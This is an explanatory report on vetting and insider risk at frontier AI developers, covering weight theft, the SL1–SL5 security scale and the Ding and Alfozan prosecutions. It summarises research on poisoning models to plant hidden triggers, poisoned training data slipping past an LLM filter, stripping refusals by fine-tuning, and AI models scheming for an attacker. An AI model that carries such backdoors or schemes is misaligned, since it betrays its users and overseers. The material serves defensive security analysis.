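# Personnel vetting and security clearance for staff with access to frontier AI systems, and the recognition of clearances between allies

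## What is protected, who can reach it, and what vetting means

Personnel vetting is any process for deciding whether to trust a person with access. It includes an employer phoning a referee and a government checking someone's debts, travel and foreign contacts before letting them read secret documents. Government vetting ends in a security clearance, a formal decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Allied governments have agreements to accept one another's clearances.

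Companies that develop frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now hold assets that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want, and many of their employees and contractors can reach those assets. Security clearances may not solve this problem, because governments designed them to guard their own secrets, and what the AI companies hold is mostly private property.

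### Model weights and training infrastructure

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, chose to focus on protecting the weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, largely for economic reasons. A thief who copies the weights pays to run the model but not to train it. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

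The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. The developer can't monitor requests to a model running on someone else's machines, and a little further training can remove the refusals it trained in. A stolen model may soon go out of date, but Nevo said this matters much less for misuse than for economic competition, since a model that can help someone do something terrible keeps that ability when a better one appears. Even in economic competition, a theft might save the thief years.

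The training infrastructure around the weights consists of the computing clusters, code, data pipelines and administrative accounts that a developer uses to train and store its models. Anyone who controls this infrastructure can influence future models.

### What an insider could do

An insider is anyone, including contractors and suppliers' staff, with authorised access to an organisation's assets. Insider risk combines the likelihood that such a person causes harm with the severity of that harm. The harm need not be intentional. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) opens with a definition that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper extends the idea to AI models working inside government agencies, but personnel vetting can address only human insiders.

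Copying the weights is the most obvious harm, and the one against which technical controls help most. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. RAND observed that most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to its weights, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface between staff and the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires two people to authorise access to weights. Weights have not always been this tightly controlled, and some were still on researchers' laptops in May 2025, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI from states.

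Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they exist in code, in documents and in people's heads, and that some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in conversation. They are valuable because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 as a result. Stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen method is of little direct use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a recipient who has these can apply the method to every later model, and no access log records what a departing researcher remembers. The developer therefore depends far more on staff being trustworthy to protect its methods than to protect a terabyte file of weights.

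An insider might alter the weights instead of stealing them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might, for example, write subtly insecure software whenever it recognises a government codebase. How much inside access this takes depends on the stage of training. Early training uses huge quantities of public text, which an outsider can contaminate. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But the outsider cannot know whether the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect.

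Later training, which shapes how the model behaves, draws mostly on private data, so an attacker generally needs to be an insider to tamper with it. User feedback is an exception, since outsiders can try to manipulate it by rating bad answers highly. An insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. In one attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model acting as the filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the experimenters had told it exactly how the attack worked. Cruder methods are easier to catch. Random changes to the weights cause a sudden drop in performance compared with saved copies, and cryptographic signatures can expose a swapped file. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the most alarming possibility, a model that schemes on the attacker's behalf without any trigger, was still beyond the models of the time. They rate insiders as "moderately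 likely" attackers and states as the most likely, though the two categories overlap when a state recruits an employee.

Disabling safeguards may take the least effort. Someone who controls a deployment could switch off its monitoring or retrain the model to stop refusing. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about May 2026, explains that developers also commonly keep "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards, for testing and research. An employee with access to one could misuse it, or let someone else in, without disabling anything.

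### Who has access

Researchers are the first group with access, though their access varies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, lists the kinds of work whose systems need the weights directly: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). A researcher who assembles data for the last stages of training may never open the weights file but still be best placed to tamper with the resulting model. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior staff work directly on training pipelines and attract little attention, while executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need.

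Infrastructure engineers keep the clusters running and deploy models. Their administrative accounts may give them access to weights they have no research reason to see. Security staff manage the keys, permissions and logs, so a disloyal member of that team could act alone or hide what others do. This is presumably one reason RAND calls for hardware to protect the monitoring logs at its stricter levels of protection.

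Data-centre technicians may have no account on the AI system, but they have physical access to the machines that run it. Model weights are normally unencrypted inside a chip while it computes, and Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design against physical attacks. A technician with tools and an hour alone with the hardware is therefore a greater security risk than the job title suggests.

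Some people who need vetting do not work for the developer. Where a developer rents its computing, the cloud company's administrators and maintenance crews work on the systems that hold the weights. Chip suppliers' engineers write the firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that firmware for AI chips usually goes unaudited. Outside evaluators need to use the models themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, access to their most capable internal models. Such access can be a security risk even when it does not include the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that the company had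 given a contractor.

Experts disagree about how many people should be able to reach the weights themselves. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. In support of small numbers, Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 people with full access. If their conduct is independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or a little over a third, so a leak is more likely than not.

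The 98% figure is invented, so the calculation only illustrates the difficulty of relying on vetting. With ten people instead of 50, and the same confidence in each, the chance of a leak is about 18%. To reduce the risk for 50 people to 10% through better vetting alone, the executive would need to be about 99.8% sure of each person, and it is hard to imagine a background check that could provide that much certainty.

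### Four decisions that share a vocabulary

People use "vetted" and "cleared" loosely to cover four separate decisions. The first, employment screening, determines whether a company should hire someone at all. The employer confirms identity, the right to work and past jobs, and may check for a criminal record. The second, vetting for a role, is narrower and usually more searching. It determines whether a person should hold a post from which they could, say, copy weights. The employer normally makes this decision too, and may have to make it again when an employee changes jobs within the company.

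Only a government can grant a security clearance. Officials investigate the person, and then another official weighs the findings and grants or refuses eligibility, a step called adjudication. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only the information their task requires. Permission to reach a particular system is a fourth decision, which both companies and governments make each time an administrator adds a name to an access list or removes one.

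A person can have some of the four without the others. For example, an engineer who still holds a high-level clearance from military work might join an AI company to maintain its public website. She has passed employment screening, but her job gives her no reason to access the model weights. Meanwhile, a colleague who has no clearance, and might not be able to get one, could train the company's best model every day without anyone breaking a rule.

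A clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information. Most frontier weights are unclassified company property, so most of the staff who handle them need no clearance. Some do, such as employees who work on classified government contracts, but they need it for access to the government's information. The model itself may be the same one the company sells to everyone else.

Even the proposals for much stricter protection are written as though model weights are not already classified. RAND's most demanding benchmark calls for protection "equivalent to" that of top-secret material, which would be odd wording if the weights were already top secret. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the American government's rules for secure facilities, replacing classified information with "SL5-protected information" and government clearances with private grades of trust. Confusingly, they also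 call the top grade a "clearance", though a company would grant it and it would have no official standing. They describe the scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of the government's, and leave open whether any private scheme can be strong enough.

### The SL1 to SL5 scale

Discussions of how well a developer protects its models usually use a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the 2024 RAND report. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the descriptions of those attackers, with a rough size for each operation.

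| Level | Type of attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
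| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 upward. RAND says that SL2 leaves them out, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers only insiders like a disgruntled employee. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. An employee whom a capable foreign service has recruited in one of these ways is in effect part of that service's operation, which puts the threat at SL4 or SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with the means then available. The scale measures only protection against theft of the weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to build a parallel set of levels for training methods. Banerjee and Aarne complain that tampering has no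 comparable framework.

There are only estimates of how secure frontier developers are. In May 2025 Thiergart put most of them at about the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that nobody states it publicly. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with some individual measures closer to SL4. This is also a judgement and cites no audit. It is hard to reconcile with the essay's own account of the contractor's access to Mythos Preview, since contractors are insiders and a system at SL3 should likely stop insiders.

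## Insider cases at AI companies

The two best-documented insider cases at frontier AI companies are both federal prosecutions in San Francisco, and neither involves model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied designs for the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. A jury convicted him, and he is appealing. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of secretly recording meetings there. He denies the charge and has not stood trial.

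### Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked at several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

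Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. The reported totals vary because prosecutors counted different things at different times. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives more than 500 confidential files, then more than 1,000 unique files in a later indictment, and more than 2,000 pages in evidence.

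Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the company as Rongshu and says that he visited it in late 2022 and began joining investor meetings around December. In 2023 he founded another Chinese company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Zhisuan claimed in one document to have experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge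 several times to make him appear to be at the office.

Ding pleaded not guilty to every count. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) presented the verdict as a landmark because of the espionage convictions.

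On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind during the months when he was copying files. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme late in 2023, after the uploads had ended. The convictions that stand are for theft, and his motive, as far as the court could establish, may have been no more than wanting to start a company.

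On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) put the number of entities at five.

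A background investigation when Google hired him probably could not have caught him, because the business ties that prosecutors described began three years later. A rule that staff declare outside work depends on their honesty, and he declared nothing. A search of Chinese company records might have turned up Zhisuan, but he founded it only in 2023, when much or all of the copying was over. Comparing his badge records with his travel or login locations might have exposed the intern's trick, but this too would have come late.

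Whatever first alerted Google did not stop an employee from uploading hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over almost a year. Automatic monitoring for that pattern of uploads is the only check that could have limited the loss while it was happening, and it does not require judging the employee's character or loyalties. A closer look at his outside interests in late 2022, when he was already attending Rongshu's investor meetings, might also have helped.

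### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked at Meta for five years. He joined OpenAI in July 2025. The prosecution concerns an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's leaders used the room to meet and to brief government officials and business partners, and only executives and their assistants could book it.

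The complaint, which a court unsealed on 13 October 2026, describes weeks of preparation. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the allegation that Alfozan first asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked for help building a continuous audio recorder, encrypting its memory card and adding speech-triggered recording. Prosecutors attribute these prompts to Alfozan and have not charged his wife. They allege that on about 28 September he hid the finished recorder behind the room's television, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a model that sells for $24.

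OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September. They were making a routine check, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows anyone installing the device. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the 28th. By 5 October OpenAI had put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier, although a picture caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes this footage as showing him planting it.

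On the same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found a second board of the same make and removed the board. He later sent the company a list of items missing from the bag, which did not include the board. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, for a trip his lawyer said they had booked beforehand.

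Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. The company could not recover any files from the recorder's memory card, so at first it was unclear whether the device had captured a conversation.

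The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* summarises a filing of 23 November by prosecutors. They said that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of these recordings included discussion of "what may be trade secrets". He had apparently sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, used AI to transcribe some and uploaded at least a few to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

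Antena 3 also reports that the recordings lasted more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors said in earlier filings that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. They also alleged that he was in contact with the minister.

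If the November filing is accurate, OpenAI discovered the recording much later than the original complaint suggested. According to the complaint, the recorder was in place for two days, but the recordings cover much of September. He had either hidden a device earlier or recorded by some other means, and the recording went unnoticed for weeks.

The defence says that prosecutors are mistaking something else for espionage. In a filing of 20 November, the engineer's lawyer wrote that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. His lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer who meant nothing worse. Another of his lawyers had pointed out that he was charged under a recording statute, and urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any"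 evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. They may still bring a more serious charge, but as of 24 November the charge was still eavesdropping.

That distinction affected his bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk on 19 October, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Prosecutors moved the next day to revoke the release, and KQED reported on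 3 December that they would argue the motion in court that day. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

It is hard to say what vetters would have concluded about him. An investigator could have found his connections with Saudi Arabia in an afternoon. His online profile listed him as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, and he had talked on a podcast about returning home one day and about advising Saudi companies with other expatriates. But many engineers who work abroad keep up with their home country's industry, and nothing in that record points to hidden microphones. It might have justified a conversation about outside interests, and perhaps a rule that he report contacts with foreign officials.

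Physical security looks more promising. If the allegations are true, people other than executives could enter a room that only executives could book. A locked door or more frequent searches for devices could have prevented or shortened the recording without anyone having to judge Alfozan. The queries to OpenAI's internal tools might also have alerted the company. A question about the size of a meeting room is innocent enough, but repeated questions about confidential meetings outside a person's work are more suspicious. OpenAI says that it used AI to identify the employee after finding the recorder. Gioino asked whether the prompts had raised an alarm before then, and had received no answer when she published.

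### Staff who leave for a competitor

An engineer can also take secrets to a domestic rival, with no foreign involvement. The former employer's usual remedy is a civil suit. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, and the plaintiff has commercial reasons to accuse a competitor's new recruit. Suing one departing employee may also discourage others from following.

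In these disputes the employer has to distinguish the files someone took from the skills they are entitled to take with them. Checks on foreign contacts or debts are unlikely to warn of a theft, because the person may have neither and may simply have a better offer. Employers can do more by reviewing downloads when someone gives notice, recovering company devices and promptly cutting off access. Ding's case supports reviewing downloads, but the review would have had to look back well beyond his last two weeks, because the files were already in his personal account by then.

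In a case connected with Google, the *Indictment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California charges three people with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, twelve counts of theft and attempted theft, and obstruction, without alleging espionage. The defendants are presumed innocent. The conspiracy charge raises the possibility of insiders working together. Anthropic's rule that two people must authorise access to weights gives strong protection against one disloyal employee, but much weaker protection against two working together.

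### Comparing the cases

| | Linwei Ding, Google | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access from the job | Confidential designs for AI supercomputers | Offices and internal tools, but not the executive conference room |
| Conduct | Uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account | Allegedly recorded dozens of meetings |
| Period | May 2022 to May 2023 | September 2026, as alleged |
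| What ended it | He stopped uploading in May 2023 and left after a final download in December | Staff found a recorder on 30 September |
| Check most likely to have helped earlier | Monitoring of uploads to personal accounts | Locked rooms and more frequent searches for devices |
| US immigration status | Permanent resident since 2021 | Permanent resident since 2020 |
| Legal position | Convicted of trade-secret theft; espionage counts overturned; appealing | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |

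These two cases cannot show that foreign nationals are more likely to steal, even if Alfozan is convicted. Mint reported both prosecutions alongside a warning from Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. She is right that "you don't have to steal an entire AI model" to do damage, since neither case concerns a stolen model.

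The cases that become public are a skewed sample. Someone has to notice the conduct, the company has to report it instead of quietly dismissing the employee, and prosecutors have to think it worth charging. A foreign connection probably makes the last two steps more likely. If half the staff with sensitive access were foreign nationals who stole as often as citizens, but their thefts were three times as likely to be prosecuted, three-quarters of the defendants would be foreign nationals. The chance that any two defendants were both foreign nationals would be about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two defendants could easily both be foreign nationals even if foreign nationals and citizens behaved the same way. Public cases also don't show how common insider theft is, because they leave out thefts that were never detected, reported or charged.

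Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many foreign nationals had similar access and did nothing wrong. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a conviction would give a rate of 100% based on one person, which could not be used to predict what another Saudi engineer would do.

A ban on foreign staff might not have kept either man out. Both were permanent residents, whom US export law generally does not treat as foreign persons, so a ban using that definition would not have covered them. While employed at Google, Ding secretly worked with one Chinese company and then founded another. This was more informative than his nationality, and would have been just as worrying if he had been born in the US.

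## How insider risk is assessed, and how well assessment predicts harm

Assessing insider risk means judging which trusted people might harm an organisation, ideally before they do. The main account of how people come to do such harm is the critical path. Shaw and Sellers described it in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015, drawing on cases of spying, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence. In their account, a person brings certain vulnerabilities to the job, comes under stress and begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The organisation then responds badly or not at all.

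### An engineer on the critical path

Shaw and Sellers begin assessing insider risk by looking at a person's predispositions, such as an illness that affects judgement, a difficult personality or a record of breaking rules. In one early study of people who attacked the computer systems of critical infrastructure, 30% had significant earlier violations, so a check for these would have found little on the other 70%. Shaw and Sellers also count ties to competitors or hostile groups, even ties explained by the person's work, and travel to places associated with adversaries, even to see family. At an AI company that recruits worldwide, a large share of the staff would have at least one of these.

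Two years in, Karl's father falls ill, and Karl loses the project he built to someone else in a reorganisation. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a clash with a colleague, before they contacted a foreign government. By the time they handed anything over, 92% had. How useful this is as a warning sign depends on how many loyal employees have had similar experiences. If 80% of them had, then even using the 92% figure, a bad experience would raise the odds that an employee is a spy by only 15%.

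Karl starts to miss shifts and argue in meetings. He borrows a colleague's login to reach a system outside his job, and copies some configuration files to a personal drive. According to Shaw and Sellers, 80% of the offenders in the 2010 study had already come to their employer's attention through behaviour like this, including lateness, arguments and security violations.

Karl's manager needs the clusters running and overlooks his conduct. Months later a security officer finds the copied files, questions Karl angrily and has him removed from the building by evening. Nobody remembers an administrative account that Karl set up in his first week, and that night he uses it to corrupt the saved copies of a model.

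Organisations have made both mistakes. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and after his capture he said that security staff had humiliated him. Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge store of classified material to WikiLeaks, kept her access to classified systems after a violent episode, though the US Army took away her weapon.

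Karl's case could have gone differently at several points. Shaw and Sellers say that very few employees show all the factors, and that good management or a change in circumstances can take even those few off the path. A manager who had noticed the missed shifts might have arranged leave, or narrowed Karl's access while his father was ill, without deciding whether he was dangerous.

The model is much weaker as a forecasting tool. Shaw and Sellers built it from cases of people who had already done harm, and they concede that the ability to predict who will do so is "not well established". Their evidence that the factors appear in roughly this order is an unpublished manuscript, and they later list the order among the hypotheses still to be tested. They also assert that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which is hard to reconcile with a case like Linwei Ding's.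 The published accounts of his trial mention no illness or grievance against Google, only a wish to start a company.

Martin and Mercer (2025) wrote in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that practitioners were still struggling to find valid and reliable signs of emerging risk. Certain personality traits, notably narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, are associated with only a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour.

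### What the known cases show

The best-known British evidence is the Insider Data Collection Study of about 120 cases from British organisations, which the government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published in 2013. *Ongoing Personnel Security*, guidance from CPNI's successor, NPSA, attributes three-quarters of the acts to employees who joined without malicious intent but whose loyalties later changed. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, cites a 2013 study in which only 6% of incidents were deliberate infiltrations.

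Those two figures leave roughly a fifth of the cases. Much of that fifth presumably consists of employees whom an outsider recruited after they had joined. They too would have joined in good faith, so the share who turned after hiring is probably higher than three-quarters. Martin and Mercer also say that most known insiders turn after joining, but Martin used to run CPNI, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

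Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers a larger American collection of about 1,100 malicious insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0% of them. In 11.5% of cases, or roughly one in nine, the insider had colluded with at least one other insider. Such an accomplice could help an insider get around the rule that two people must authorise access to model weights, if the accomplice had the right permissions.

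Only 4.6% of the insiders in the Carnegie Mellon data showed signs of disgruntlement, which is surprising given how central grievance is to the critical path. In a 2005 study of computer sabotage, by contrast, a bad event at work triggered the insider's actions in 62% of cases. Part of the gap may come from how researchers coded the files, since a record of an offence may not mention how the offender felt about his employer. The kind of offence probably matters too, because sabotage is usually meant to hurt somebody, whereas an insider may sell or reuse information without bearing a grudge. An AI company that watches for angry staff may therefore be better prepared for sabotage of a model than for its theft.

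The longest American record of spies comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre that has published reports on espionage by Americans since 1992. The fourth report covers 209 people since 1947. It draws on open sources and includes leaks and work as a foreign government's agent as well as classic spying. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, examined Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017.

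The 209 people amount to about three a year. Some four million Americans hold clearances, according to Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, in *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The comparison is rough, because the number of clearances has changed over the decades and not every spy had one, but it shows how rarely the authorities catch a spy.

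Shaw and Sellers, citing a PERSEREC handbook, report that 20 of 24 Americans convicted of spying had difficulties with alcohol. The figure means little unless we know how many loyal colleagues in similar jobs drank as much. Heavy drinkers may also make more mistakes and so be caught more often, which would leave sober spies under-represented among those convicted.

The public cases at AI companies have the same bias, and so does every study of this kind. *Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005) criticizes the sabotage study for covering only attacks that somebody noticed, and points out that an attack that disrupts a network is much easier to notice than a theft. Known cases probably include too many angry, careless people and too few patient ones. Trained infiltrators are among the most patient insiders, so their true share may well be above 6%.

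If most insiders become a threat only after they are hired, pre-employment screening will miss most of them, however thorough it is. Screening is still useful. Infiltrators may be rare among known insiders partly because screening turns them away, and an organisation that stopped screening might soon see more of them. An AI company targeted by foreign intelligence services also faces more infiltration attempts than the average British employer in the CPNI study. But the cases show that a clean result at entry becomes less informative as the years pass.

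### Why most alarms are false

Even a good test can flag mostly innocent people when the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose an AI company with 3,000 staff has three hostile insiders and uses a screen that flags 80% of hostile people and 5% of everyone else. On average, the screen will flag 2.4 of the three hostile insiders and about 150 of the 2,997 innocent staff, so fewer than 2% of those flagged are hostile. If managers dismissed everyone flagged, they would lose about 62 innocent employees for each hostile insider they removed.

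Catching all three hostile people would barely improve the screen, because the 150 innocent people would still be on the list. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the list to be hostile, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 1,250. Nobody knows how close real vetting comes to that, since an employer seldom learns whether an applicant it turned away would have done harm.

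The polygraph is one of the few screening tools whose accuracy researchers have tried to measure. It records breathing, heart activity and sweating while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying produces a bodily reaction. In its 2003 review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, imagined using a polygraph to test 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the test was slightly more accurate than studies had typically found.

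Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must look before someone fails. If they set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail. If they set it much higher, only 39 innocent people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

| Screen | Hostile people it flags | Innocent people it flags | Share of those flagged who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company: 3,000 staff, 3 hostile | 2.4 on average | About 150 | 1.6% |
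| Polygraph, low threshold: 10,000 staff, 10 spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, high threshold: 10,000 staff, 10 spies | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

The US National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. A pass can also cause harm by creating a false sense of security. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

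Defenders of screening can argue that it also deters people who never take the test. Martin and Mercer point out that visible security measures may discourage bad actors from applying and may make would-be insiders already on the staff expect to be caught. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests can deter people and prompt confessions, so long as people believe the tests work. Deterrence is plausible but very hard to measure, because the people whom screening puts off do not appear in the figures. Intrusive screening will also put off some honest engineers, who can usually find work elsewhere.

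The better reply is that a flag should only start an inquiry. In the invented company, a person on the list is about 16 times as likely to be hostile as a colleague picked at random, which justifies a closer look but not dismissal. If that closer look had the same error rates as the screen, it would leave about two hostile people and seven or eight innocent ones under suspicion. One in five of them would then be hostile, and the group would be small enough for investigators to examine properly.

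The drawback is that two imperfect stages in a row catch only 64% of the insiders. The improvement also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the screen and the investigators both treat foreign travel as suspicious, the investigators will mostly confirm the screen's errors.

### What employers watch after hiring

Since most known insiders turned after they were hired, an employer has to keep assessing people while they work. Governments continuously vet the records of cleared staff, and nuclear plants train supervisors to notice changes in behaviour. Kelly said that an organisation with a sensitive mission should assume that its vetting has failed and that it already has an insider. American agencies began setting up uniform insider-threat programmes on that assumption after Manning's disclosures, and were still doing so when Edward Snowden took far more sensitive material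 from the National Security Agency.

Access logs and download records are the obvious place to look, and Martin and Mercer mention two kinds of software that can help. Behaviour analytics compares a user's activity with what is normal, so an engineer who usually opens 40 files a day but opens 4,000 on a Sunday will stand out. Data loss prevention tools report or block transfers, such as an upload to a personal account. Employers also need to review who has access to what, because people tend to keep their old permissions when they change jobs within a company.

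Little has been published on how often these tools raise false alarms. But because they test everyone every day and malicious insiders are rare, even a low error rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections. A tool that wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each day would give a company of 3,000 three false alarms a day, or about 750 in a working year. Kelly said that most minor violations come from people trying to get their work done, and Shlegeris replied that this makes the malicious ones harder to spot. Snowden, for example, asked colleagues for their passwords on the pretext that his job required them, and a helpful colleague has no obvious reason to refuse such a request.

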